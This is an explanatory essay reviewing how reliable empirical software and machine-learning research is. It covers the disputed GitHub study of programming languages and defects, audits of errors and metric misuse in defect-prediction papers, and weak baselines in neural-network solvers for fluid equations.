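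Ray and colleagues corrected this in a revised version, *A large-scale study of programming languages and code quality in GitHub* (2017), published in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. TypeScript's coefficient moved from −0.43 to +0.15 and was no longer significant. JavaScript's coefficient also lost significance, which left nine languages with significant coefficients.

### What the reanalysis changed

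For *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) obtained data and part of the code from the original authors. They first repeated the analysis unchanged and reported that they had reproduced ten of the 11 associations. The exception was PHP, with a p-value of 0.009, which is strange because they accepted Ruby with a larger p-value. At the usual threshold of 0.05, all 11 associations would count as reproduced.

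They then cleaned the data in three ways.

- They deleted 27,450 duplicate commits. The dataset included 18 projects related to Bitcoin, many of them copies of one another, so the same bug fix could count several times.
- They removed TypeScript. Only 16 of the 41 projects with that label contained any, and the three largest of these held only declarations, which describe code written elsewhere.
- They removed V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's browser. V8 is mostly C++, but the dataset had almost none of its C++ commits and 2,907 JavaScript ones, which were mainly tests for errors in the missing C++ code. The original analysis had therefore blamed JavaScript for faults in C++.

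Cleaning removed only about 6% of the data, but Berger and colleagues could not repair some larger gaps. The dataset lacked about a fifth of the commits it should have contained, including 80% of the Perl commits, and it left out the header files in which C and C++ programmers often put working code.

The table converts the coefficients into percentages above or below average for the 11 languages at issue. The first three columns of results use a threshold of 0.05 without correction for multiple tests. The last column allows for errors in the bug labels and uses a much stricter threshold. It also compares each language with the average of the languages, whereas the other columns use the average of the dataset, which gives more weight to languages with more data. "Ns" means not significant.

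| Language | 2014 study | 2017 revision | After cleaning | After all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | +26% | +20% | +26% | +17% |
| Objective-C | +20% | +16% | +15% | +11% (ns) |
| C | +16% | +12% | +12% | +8% (ns) |
| PHP | +16% | +11% | +11% | +7% (ns) |
| Python | +11% | +8% | +8% | +6% (ns) |
| JavaScript | +6% | +3% (ns) | +3% (ns) | +3% (ns) |
| Ruby | −14% | −12% | −14% | −8% |
| Haskell | −21% | −23% | −21% | −11% |
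| Scala | −24% | −21% | −22% | −12% (ns) |
| Clojure | −25% | −26% | −27% | −14% |
| TypeScript | −35% | +16% (ns) | removed | removed |

Cleaning the data changed the estimates very little once TypeScript was excluded. The later adjustments for label errors and multiple tests did more to reduce the number of languages with a statistically significant association with defects.

### How many of the bug fixes were bug fixes

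Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check a sample of the labels. They picked 20 projects at random and took ten flagged and ten unflagged commits from each. Three developers judged each commit, which counted as a bug fix if at least two of them said it was. They found that 36% of the flagged commits were not bug fixes and that 11% of the unflagged ones were.

The search made some obvious mistakes. It matched strings of letters instead of whole words, so it flagged a commit about "infix operators" because "infix" contains "fix". It also flagged a commit that improved the wording of error messages and another that replaced tabs with spaces.

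To see how much this mattered, Berger and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

1. Draw projects at random from the dataset, allowing the same project to come up more than once.
2. In each project, count each flagged commit as a real bug fix with a probability of 0.64, and each unflagged commit with a probability of 0.11.
3. Run the regression on the new counts and record the coefficients.
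4. Repeat this 100,000 times and see how much the coefficients vary.

The second step reduces the differences between projects' counts. Suppose two projects have 1,000 commits each, and the keyword search flags 400 in one and 200 in the other. The adjusted counts average 322 and 216, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5. This is the main reason the percentages in the last column of the table are so much smaller.

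The adjustment assumes that a flagged commit is equally likely to be a real bug fix in every project. If instead the keyword search catches the same share of real fixes in every project and wrongly flags the same share of other commits, the original counts understate the differences between projects, and a correction should increase them. The bootstrap therefore can't show that the true associations are weaker than Ray and colleagues reported.

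Neither assumption fits the sample well. Berger and colleagues found that 80% of the flags were wrong in DesignPatternsPHP, a collection of teaching examples, compared with 10% in tengine, a more structured project. Programmers on a third project wrote that they "closed" issues instead of "fixing" them, so the search missed many of their repairs. If such habits differ between language communities, they could create an association between language and defects even where the software is equally reliable.

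The original authors Ray, Devanbu and Filkov disputed the 36% figure in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*. They re-examined 12 of the commits the developers had rejected and judged that ten were bug fixes, one was not, and one was debatable. They did not explain how they chose the 12. They also pointed out that they had reported 84% precision for their own method.

The critics answered both points in Berger, Maj and colleagues' *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019). The 84% came from a test of how well the software sorted bug fixes into types such as memory errors and security errors. That test began with commits already labelled as bug fixes, so it could not show whether the labels were right. The 2014 paper confirms this. The critics also listed all 71 of the 197 commits that the developers had rejected, and disagreed with the developers about six. If those six are not counted as errors, the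 error rate is 33%.

The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 projects, which differ widely, and because people disagree about what counts as a bug. But the critics have the much stronger argument. They published the full list of commits, and many are clearly not bug fixes.

### Which version to criticise

Ray and colleagues also objected that the critics had compared their results with the 2014 paper, although the 2017 revision had replaced it and no longer contained the TypeScript error. Ray's team had posted corrected copies on their website by early 2015 and had written to the conference's chairs.

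The critics replied that they had asked for the 2017 data but received the 2014 data without being told. They compared the two papers number by number and attributed the whole difference to the removal of 1,375 TypeScript bug fixes. Neither the official copy of the 2014 paper nor the revision mentioned the error.

The original authors should have disclosed the correction in the revision. But their complaint is partly fair, because the fall from 11 languages to four includes TypeScript and JavaScript, which they had already given up. A fall from nine to four would describe the disagreement better.

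### The choice of correction and the case of PHP

The rebuttal's main statistical objection was to the critics' use of the Bonferroni correction, which Ray and colleagues considered too strict. They preferred the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and noted that, with it, the critics' cleaned data supported the results for seven of the nine languages in the 2017 revision.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections give different results for PHP. When Berger and colleagues repeated the original analysis, PHP had a p-value of 0.009 among tests of 17 languages. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/17, or about 0.003, so PHP is not significant under that correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on PHP's rank when the p-values are ordered from smallest to largest. Seven languages had clearly smaller p-values, and those for JavaScript and Python, which were also below 0.01,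 may have been smaller too, so PHP ranked between eighth and tenth. Its threshold was therefore between 0.024 and 0.029, well above its p-value, so PHP is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

This disagreement disappears once the data are cleaned. PHP's p-value rises to 0.039, which is significant at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 but not after either correction. Its Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-value is 0.075. Ray and colleagues called the gap between 0.05 and 0.075 small, and they were right, since it hardly justifies accepting an association on one side of the threshold and dismissing it on the other. But the same argument weakens the claim about PHP in their own 2017 revision, where the p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05.

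The choice of significance threshold mattered about as much as the choice of correction. Ray and colleagues used 0.05, while Berger and colleagues used 0.01 for their corrected tests. The next table shows how many languages remain significant in the cleaned data, before adjusting for label errors.

| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9 | 7 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 7 | 5 |
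| Bonferroni | 5 | 4 |

Berger and colleagues wrote that seven languages were left after cleaning. Elsewhere in the same paper, they wrote that cleaning alone eliminated six of the original 11, which would leave five. The rebuttal pointed out that they had misread their own table, in which C and Objective-C have p-values of 0.007 and 0.005.

At a threshold of 0.05, the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections give different results only for C and Objective-C. C++, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala remain significant under both. Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice for a broad survey of languages, where one false positive among several findings does limited harm. The critics used Bonferroni in the bootstrap because they were calculating confidence intervals and knew of no generally accepted way to adjust those with Benjamini-Hochberg.

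Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix mislabeled commits. A p-value depends on the assumption that the counts measure what the researcher thinks they measure. With about 1,100 observations, a consistent difference between languages in how programmers write commit messages could easily produce a very small p-value.

### Other explanations for the differences

Even with perfect labels, defect counts might differ between languages because of who uses them and for what. Ray and colleagues warned in their 2014 abstract that the results might reflect certain personality types preferring particular languages. Shape of Code's *A study, a replication, and a rebuttal* (2019) suggests that the number of users might also matter, since programs with more users attract more bug reports. The dataset had no measure of the number of users. Ray and colleagues counted repairs instead of reports, but a report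 from a user often leads to a repair.

Berger and colleagues list several other problems. Bug-fixing commits generally become a smaller share of the total as a project ages, and some languages have older projects than others. The original regression adjusted for age, but perhaps not adequately. A tenth of the developers made half of the commits, so a few prolific people could affect the result for a language. In two projects that the critics examined, only about 5% of the bugs were related to the language, whereas a mistake such as choosing the wrong network port is equally easy to make in Haskell and C++.

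Ray and colleagues replied that every observational study leaves something uncontrolled, and that refusing to do such studies for this reason would keep people ignorant. This is a reasonable defence of studying GitHub, but it does not help much in deciding whether language affects defects, because the effect of language is probably modest and several uncontrolled factors could have effects as large.

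The results for the critics' final four languages also give little support to the popular explanation that static typing or functional programming prevents bugs. C++ had more bug fixes than average, while Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. Haskell is statically typed but Clojure is not, and Ruby is not a functional language.

Both sides agreed that the differences were small, and the critics called them exceedingly small, partly because their predictions for individual projects overlapped heavily even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes. But their final estimates still give C++ about 36% more bug-fixing commits than Clojure on average. A team starting one project could learn little from that difference, but it would matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of projects if the company knew that the language caused it. The main reasons not to choose a language based on these results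 are therefore the doubtful labels and the other explanations.

### A Bayesian analysis of the same data

Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, stayed out of the quarrel and used the dataset to demonstrate a different kind of statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the analyst uses the data. It combines this with the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data for each possible value. The result is a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards:

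posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Researchers can use the posterior to calculate directly, for example, the probability that one language has more bug fixes than another. A p-value can't provide this probability because it is calculated by assuming there is no difference. The probability depends on the prior and the model. Furia and colleagues chose weak priors, which allowed anything from almost no bugs to tens of thousands in a project, so the data largely determined the results.

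They built three negative binomial models. The simplest included only the language, and they rejected it because data simulated from it had averages more than ten times too high. The second model added commits, inserted lines, age and developers, and closely resembled the models in the earlier papers. The most complex model let the influence of each of these factors vary by language and gave every project its own term, which could account for differences such as how strictly a team reports and repairs bugs.

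Furia and colleagues then estimated how well each model would predict data it had not seen. The most complex model beat the second by about seven standard errors. This is good evidence that projects differ in important ways that size, age and the number of developers do not capture. When they used the model to simulate ten randomly chosen projects, the distributions of bugs had very different averages and shapes.

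The project terms are limited, however, because about 64% of the projects appear in the data with only one language. Those projects offer no comparison of two languages within the same team, so the model has to separate the effects of project and language by comparing different projects.

Language rankings depended heavily on the kind of project. C++ was one of the two languages with the most bugs in all but the largest projects, where it did better than average. TypeScript had the fewest bugs in large and medium projects but the most in the smallest, which Furia and colleagues took as a sign of bad data. They had used the original, uncleaned dataset to see whether their method would reveal such problems. Their results also suggested that the number of inserted lines was a poor measure of project size, as the critics had argued on other grounds.

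By the traditional criterion of whether the 95% interval excludes zero, only TypeScript's coefficient differs clearly from zero. But a single coefficient does not describe a language in such a model, because the language also changes the influence of commits, age and the other factors. Furia and colleagues therefore reported distributions of predicted bugs for particular situations.

For a two-year project with 30 developers, each making one commit and adding ten lines a day, the model predicts that Python will tend to have more bugs than Ruby, though the predictions for the two languages overlap considerably. Another comparison simulated projects with the same characteristics as the real ones and changed only the language. CoffeeScript had more bugs than Go in only about 8.5% of the simulations. Readers can judge whether that is convincing enough for the decision they face, whereas calling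 the result "significant" or "not significant" would hide how strong the evidence is.

In the same kind of comparison, C# consistently had more bugs than C. In the 2014 regression, C had 16% more bug fixes than average and C# was close to average. Two defensible models of the same data thus rank these languages in opposite orders, which is a strong reason not to trust any single ranking.

Bayesian analysis does not remove the problems of labelling and confounding. Furia and colleagues used the original bug labels, so their distributions describe commits that contain certain words as much as they describe bugs. Bayesian analysis also does not prevent selective reporting, since an analyst can try several priors and models and publish only the most attractive. Furia and colleagues published all three of their models and their scripts, and the author who developed the first complete analysis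 avoided reading the two earlier papers until it was finished. Their guidelines, however, allow researchers to present only the final model if they can justify the choice, which seems too generous when the justification comes after the results.

### How an association became a cause

Berger and colleagues examined the papers that had cited the 2014 study by December 2018. Most mentioned it only in passing or discussed its methods. Of the citations that discussed its findings, four described an association between languages and bugs, while 26 implied that the language caused the differences in bugs. One paper stated that C, C++ and especially Objective-C are more prone to failure than other languages. Another said that strong languages have better code quality than weak ones.

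Ray and colleagues objected that they were not responsible for how other people read their work. They said that they had written about associations, and that "effect" is a standard statistical term that need not mean a cause. Their papers contain clear warnings against a causal reading, including one in the abstract. But the same abstract reports that "language design does have a significant, but modest effect on software quality", and one of the citations that the critics counted as causal repeats this sentence almost word for word.

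Other passages are harder to defend as statistical vocabulary. The 2014 paper concludes that the data indicate functional languages "are better than procedural languages", and the heading of its main table says that some languages "induce fewer defects". The critics found seven similar sentences in the 2017 revision. The original authors wrote two of the 26 causal citations.

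## Errors and missing information in studies that predict software defects

Researchers also use records of past bugs to predict where others will turn up. They train a model on software components, such as files or classes, whose defects they already know. The model labels other components as likely or unlikely to contain defects, using measurements such as length, complexity and how often programmers have changed them. A company could use these labels to decide where to focus its testing.

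Hundreds of studies have compared learning algorithms for this task without settling which is best.

### Who did the research

In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) investigated why the results of defect-prediction studies differ so much. They started with an earlier review of 208 studies from 2000 to 2010 and kept the 42 that met their quality criteria and gave enough detail, which supplied 600 results. The studies had measured success in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and negative for anything worse. The median was 0.31, and some results were below zero.

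They then calculated how much of the variation in MCC could be explained by four factors. One was the research group, which they defined as a cluster of people connected by co-authorship. There were 23 groups.

| Factor | Variation explained by this factor alone | Variation credited to it in the joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Dataset | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Type of measurements | 12.4% | 5.2% |
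| Learning algorithm | 8.2% | 1.3% |

Most of the studies set out to compare algorithms, but the algorithm explained only 1.3% of the variation in results, while the research group explained 31%. Shepperd and colleagues concluded that it "matters more who does the work than what is done". They suggested that groups differ in expertise, since people tend to know their favourite algorithm better than others, and that some groups unintentionally bias their results.

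The joint analysis exaggerates the contrast because it attributes any variation that factors share to whichever factor was entered first. The researchers entered the group first because it explained 31.01% of the variation on its own, compared with 31.00% for the dataset. Together the two explained 42.2%. If they had entered the dataset first, the analysis would have attributed 31.0% to the dataset and only 11.2% to the group. The first column of the table gives a fairer comparison, in which the group explains about four times as much variation as the algorithm.

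In *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) objected that the research group is associated with the other factors because researchers reuse the same materials from one study to the next. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of datasets. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1, the group's association was 0.65 with the type of measurements and 0.56 with the dataset. When they reran the joint analysis with the factors in all 24 possible orders, the group and the dataset each tended to look most important when entered early.

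To hold the dataset constant, they then looked only at results from Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. A model containing the type of measurements and the algorithm explained 36% of the variation in these results, after an adjustment for the model's complexity, while one containing the research group and the algorithm explained 19%. They concluded that the group's apparent influence probably came from its tendency to reuse datasets and measurements.

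In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (2017), Shepperd, Hall and Bowes pointed out that Eclipse supplied only 126 of the 600 results and seven of the 23 research groups. They repeated the analysis on 351 results from NASA's datasets, which all used the same type of measurements. The research group explained 21.2% of the variation and the algorithm 4.9%. Their own figures for Eclipse were 17.8% for the measurements, 3.6% for the group and 2.4% for the algorithm. They conceded that the group is probably a proxy for other things, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis.

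The NASA results are good evidence that the research group matters even when the type of measurements and the family of datasets stay the same. But that family includes data from several projects, and groups may have chosen different projects or cleaned the data differently. Fifteen of the 23 groups also contributed only one paper each, so for them nobody can separate the group's influence from anything peculiar to that paper. The meta-analysis therefore shows that published results depend heavily on something other than the algorithm, but despite its title, it does not show that the cause is bias.

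### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the correct and incorrect predictions among components predicted to be defective and among those predicted to be defect-free. Here is one for 100 components, 20 of which are defective.

| | Actually defective | Actually clean |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled defective | 16 (true positives, TP) | 16 (false positives, FP) |
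| Labelled clean | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 64 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures of performance all come from these four numbers:

- Precision is the share of components labelled defective that really are: TP/(TP + FP) = 16/32 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of defective components that the model finds: TP/(TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80.
- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (TP + TN)/100 = 0.80.
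- F1 combines precision and recall: 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 32/52 = 0.62.
- MCC is the correlation between the labels and the truth: (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.51.

Precision, recall and accuracy are all calculated from the same four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), so a reader can often detect a mistake without seeing the data. Suppose a paper reports 100 components, 20 of them defective, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.90. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the others imply an accuracy of about 0.80.

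1. A recall of 0.8 means that the model found 16 of the 20 defective components and missed four.
2. A precision of 0.5 means that those 16 were half of the components it labelled defective, so it also raised 16 false alarms.
3. That makes 20 wrong labels out of 100, so the accuracy must be 0.80.

The reported accuracy of 0.90 is impossible. Even if precision and recall were rounded to one decimal place, the accuracy could be no higher than 0.83.

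Averages over several rounds of testing need not obey these formulas exactly, so a reader should be more careful when a paper reports them. Suppose a model labels one component defective in the first round and is right, then labels 20 defective in the second and is right about ten. Its average precision is 0.75, but its precision over both rounds together is 11/21, or 0.52. A mismatch between averages is a reason to ask the authors how they calculated them.

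### Errors in 49 papers

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, checked 2,456 results from 49 papers for inconsistencies. They used a program that reconstructs the confusion matrix from whatever a paper reports and tests it against six rules, allowing for rounding. For example, no measure may fall outside its possible range, and the share of defective components must roughly match the share the paper gives for its dataset.

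It found 262 inconsistent results in 16 papers, which is 11% of all the results, or about 15% of those with enough information to check.

The researchers also looked for papers that ran several significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Only 13 papers used significance tests, and 12 of these ran more than one. The median number of tests was 100 and the maximum 2,000. Six papers made no correction and a seventh corrected only some of its tests. One paper had both an inconsistent confusion matrix and uncorrected tests, so 22 of the 49 papers (45%) contained at least one demonstrable error.

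The audit itself contains errors, but they do not affect its main result. It gives the number of uncheckable results as 823 in one place and 715 in another. It also reports that 22 of the 35 papers with checkable confusion matrices had errors, but its table shows that three of those 22 were among the other 14 papers, so the correct figure is 19 of 35.

The 49 papers were a convenience sample. Three of the researchers had already collected them for a review of models that learn without labelled examples, so the 45% may not hold for defect prediction as a whole. The audit did not establish what caused the inconsistencies, some of which may be typing errors, or whether correcting them would change any paper's conclusions. A paper that reported too little to check could not fail the confusion-matrix test, so the true error rate among these 49 papers is probably higher than 45%.

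### Scores that look good without skill

Accuracy can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. In the example above, someone who calls all 100 components clean is right about 80 of them. That gives an accuracy of 0.80, the same as the model that found 16 of the 20 defects. Defective components are usually a minority, so high accuracy is often easy to achieve and is weak evidence that a model is useful.

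F1 avoids this problem, since a model that finds no defects scores zero. But a model that labels every component defective, without distinguishing between them, can still score well. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of components that are defective. If that share is *p*, then F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With 20% defective, F1 is 0.33. With half defective, it is 0.67, which is higher than the 0.62 of the model in the example.

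An F1 score is hard to interpret without the share of defective components, *p*. A reader who knows *p* can compare the score with 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A model that scores above this figure does better than guessing, but a lower score doesn't rule that out, because a model that labels only a few components defective can be very reliable about those and still have a low F1.

This problem arises because F1 leaves out true negatives. The measure comes from information retrieval, where it doesn't matter how many irrelevant web pages a search engine correctly ignored. True negatives matter in defect prediction because a software team needs to know which components it can safely test less.

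*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) gives an example in which F1 ranks a model that is slightly worse than guessing above a better one. The better model is tested on 100 components, ten of them defective. It correctly flags five defective components and wrongly flags five clean ones, so its F1 is 0.50 and its MCC is 0.44. The other model is tested on 20 components, half of them defective. It correctly flags six and wrongly flags seven, which gives it a higher F1, 0.52, but an MCC of about −0.10.

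MCC uses all four counts and is close to zero when a model guesses at random. If a model gives every component the same label, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually record the result as 0. MCC can be unreliable when defects are extremely rare, and it doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is for a particular team.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

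Because the measures capture different aspects of performance, an author can often determine which model ranks best by choosing the measure. Suppose a second model, B, makes predictions for the same 100 components as the model in the first example, here called A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective components found, out of 20 | 16 | 9 |
| False alarms | 16 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.88 |
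| Precision | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.51 | 0.58 |

If model A has higher recall and F1 and model B has higher accuracy and MCC, the researcher who invented each model can report only the two measures on which it scores higher. Every number in both papers would be correct. Choosing the measures after seeing the results is selective reporting, just like reporting only the best random seed.

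Researchers can choose from many measures of how well a model predicts defects. *On the Use of Deep Learning in Software Defect Prediction* (2022), a review, counted 69 studies that used F1 or a closely related measure, 40 that used the area under the curve (which measures how well a model ranks components across all possible cut-offs) and 28 that used accuracy. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (2023) warns that inconsistent evaluation is very likely to create "false progress".

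*The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (Yao and Shepperd, 2021) examines how often the choice between F1 and MCC changes which model scores better. Yao and Shepperd found 38 studies that reported both metrics and extracted 12,471 comparisons between two models on the same data. In 2,737 of them (22%), one model scored higher on F1 and the other on MCC.

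The two measures disagreed much more often when the models had similar F1 scores. Where the scores differed by less than about 0.03, the measures disagreed in 1,364 of 4,080 comparisons (33%), compared with 11% in the third of comparisons with the largest differences. Yao and Shepperd mistakenly wrote that a small difference in F1 is as likely as not to point in the wrong direction. They had calculated odds of 0.5, meaning one disagreement for every two agreements, and read them as a probability of 0.5.

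They also call the reversed results erroneous, which assumes that the MCC result is the correct one. MCC is often the better guide, but a team that makes software for medical devices might reasonably prefer model A, because it finds seven more defective components, even though it also raises 15 more false alarms. The 22% is better understood as a measure of how much freedom researchers have. It doesn't show how many of them used that freedom to favour their own models, and the 38 studies in the sample had reported both measures.

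Publishing the confusion matrix would largely remove this freedom. The matrix has only four numbers per result, and readers could use them to calculate whichever measure they need.

### Nine problems in 101 papers

A larger and more recent audit, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) by Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, used a random sample. The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 7,375 documents, many of them irrelevant. They went through each year's documents in random order until they had 20 suitable papers from that year. They also included one paper they had used for training, which brought the total to 101. They estimated that the database held about 1,585 suitable papers.

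Two of the researchers read each paper and settled any disagreements. They looked for nine types of problem and counted 427 instances, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none.

| Problem | Papers, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Reliance on misleading measures, such as accuracy or F1 | 68 |
| No measure of how much results varied | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
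| No way to compare the model with guessing | 43 |
| Too little information to reproduce the study | 42 |
| No clear link or reference to the data | 34 |
| No testing on unseen data, or unclear whether there was any | 31 |
| Multiple significance tests without correction | 18 |

The total of 427 includes both serious and minor problems. A paywall, for example, inconveniences readers but does not make an experiment wrong. Some of the problems also overlap, since a paper with no link to its code or data tends to do badly on reproducibility. The researchers judged reproducibility with 27 yes-or-no questions and counted a paper as having a problem if it failed more than half of them.

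The 31 papers in the second-last row are more worrying. A model can memorise the examples it learned from, so testing it on those examples may make it look far better than it is. In 24 of these papers, the readers found no sign that the researchers had tested the model on anything else, and in the other seven the readers could not tell whether they had.

Forty-six of the papers included significance tests, with a median of 24 tests each and a maximum of 704. Eighteen of the 46 did not correct for multiple comparisons.

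Only 19 papers linked to their code. Links to data were more common, but 24 of the 67 papers with links had at least one that no longer worked. Readers who want to know why two groups got different results from the same algorithm will usually have to write to the authors.

The sample also included two papers with strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "novel insects" for "new bugs". Such phrases can be a sign that somebody ran copied text through translation software to disguise it, a practice associated with businesses that sell fake papers. Destefanis and colleagues asked the authors, editors and publishers to retract both papers, without success. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that between 0.2% and 7% of papers in the field have this problem.

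This audit sampled papers at random, so it represents the field better than the 2019 one, but the typical paper in it was not influential. The median paper received 1.2 citations a year, and a quarter had none. However, well-cited papers were not clearly better. Journal papers had slightly fewer problems than conference papers (a median of four compared with five), but this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only problems with the experiments themselves. They also found no improvement between 2019 and 2023.

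Comparing the two audits can't show whether the field has improved since the earlier papers, because the 2026 audit did not check whether the numbers in each confusion matrix were consistent, and the 2019 audit did not look for most of the nine problems. Neither team reran the experiments, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. Neither audit could detect measures, datasets or runs that authors tried and left out, so they provide evidence of errors and poor reporting but hardly any of selective reporting.

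Martin Shepperd is an author of the 2014 meta-analysis, both studies of F1 and both audits. If results in this field depend so much on who does the research, that is a reason for other researchers to check these findings, especially as the 2026 audit counts the use of F1 as a problem. An audit from outside the field, cited by Destefanis and colleagues, offers some support. Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found inconsistent performance scores in about 30% of them.

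## Weak baselines in machine learning for fluid equations

To predict how air will flow over a wing, engineers have to solve partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate changes over time to differences across space. Most of these equations have no known exact solution, so a program called a numerical solver divides space into a grid of cells and advances the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

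Researchers run a conventional solver many times, train a neural network on the results, and then use the network to predict the flow in new cases. Dozens of papers report that the network is faster than the solver, in one case by a factor of a million. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined whether these comparisons were fair. The solver is the baseline, and a mediocre network can easily beat it if the researchers choose a slow solver or run it at needlessly high accuracy.

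### Two rules for a fair comparison

McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Authors often time a less accurate network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. But the solver can also trade accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid, and a fair comparison has to include that option. This applies even if the network's solution looks like the accurate solver's, because the solver's coarse-grid solution will often look much the same too.

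The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation. Some solvers are orders of magnitude faster than others, and even specialists struggle to predict which will be fastest on a given problem. One paper in the review timed a two-dimensional program on a one-dimensional problem.

They also recommend that authors justify their choice of hardware and say how many times someone would have to use the network before it saved as much computation as its training required. They did not fail any paper for ignoring these recommendations.

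### A speed-up that disappears at equal accuracy

Suppose a network predicts a two-dimensional flow in 0.01 seconds with an error of 1%, and a solver takes 4 seconds on a grid of 256 × 256 cells with an error of 0.02%. The network seems to be 400 times faster.

Halving the number of cells along each side of the solver's grid leaves a quarter as many cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the running time falls to an eighth. With a common type of solver, the error rises fourfold.

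| Solver's grid | Solver's error | Solver's time (seconds) | Network's apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.02% | 4.0 | 400 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.08% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.32% | 0.063 | 6 |
| 36 × 36 | 1.0% | 0.011 | 1.1 |

At equal accuracy, the two methods are about equally fast. The original comparison was meaningless because it did not match their accuracy, and the solver itself runs 350 times faster when it is allowed to be less accurate.

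The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, the most cited network in the review, reported a run time of 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a solver on a 256 × 256 grid, and described the network as up to three orders of magnitude faster. McGreivy and Hakim used a different solver on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, which represented the solution in each cell as a curved surface instead of a single value. The network was seven times faster than this solver. Some of that speedup may come from the hardware, because the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

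The cost of training makes the comparison less favourable still. The number of cases needed to recover it is

cases needed = (time to generate data and train) / (solver's time per case − network's time per case)

In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of calculation to the network's own demonstration problem, which required 30,000 predictions. The whole job took about 12 hours with the network, nearly all of it spent generating data and training, and 18 hours with the original solver, so a 440-fold speed-up per case became 1.5-fold overall. The network would start to save time after about 20,000 cases. Against a solver that takes 0.035 seconds per case, as the sevenfold figure implies, it would need about 1.4 million cases, if the 12 hours stay the same and the faster solver is accurate enough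 for that job.

### What the review found

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed such as grid size, with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 (93%) claimed to outperform the solver, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

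Of the 76 claims of superiority, 60 (79%) rested on a weak baseline. Just over 40 broke the rule on equal accuracy and 25 used an inefficient solver, with some doing both. Two more were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair articles made much smaller claims, and any speed-up they reported was at most fivefold.

The ratings required judgment, and McGreivy knew what each article had claimed when applying the rules. McGreivy and Hakim had also made up their minds early. In a 2022 conference abstract, *In Computational Physics, Machine Learning Research is a Speculative Bubble*, they wrote that all the most impressive and most cited papers lacked a state-of-the-art baseline. They were more careful in the review, where they passed the third most cited article, gave authors the benefit of the doubt when the raters were unsure, and explained every rating. They also emailed the authors and received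 15 replies about 23 articles. Six replies expressed disagreement, and after considering all 15, McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings. Some of the 60 verdicts may still be wrong, but weak baselines would be uncommon only if an implausibly large number were.

### Ten results with stronger solvers

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran the comparisons in ten of the articles using a better solver, a coarser grid or both. The problems include advection (a flow carrying something along), Burgers' equation (a simple model of how shocks form) and Poisson's equation (which solvers often use to find the pressure).

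| Problem | Network's advantage as published | Against the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2D flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D flow, more viscous | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D flow, network inside a solver | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' | 4–8 times coarser grid | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
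| 1D Burgers' | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' and wave equations | much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 2D Poisson | 2–3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
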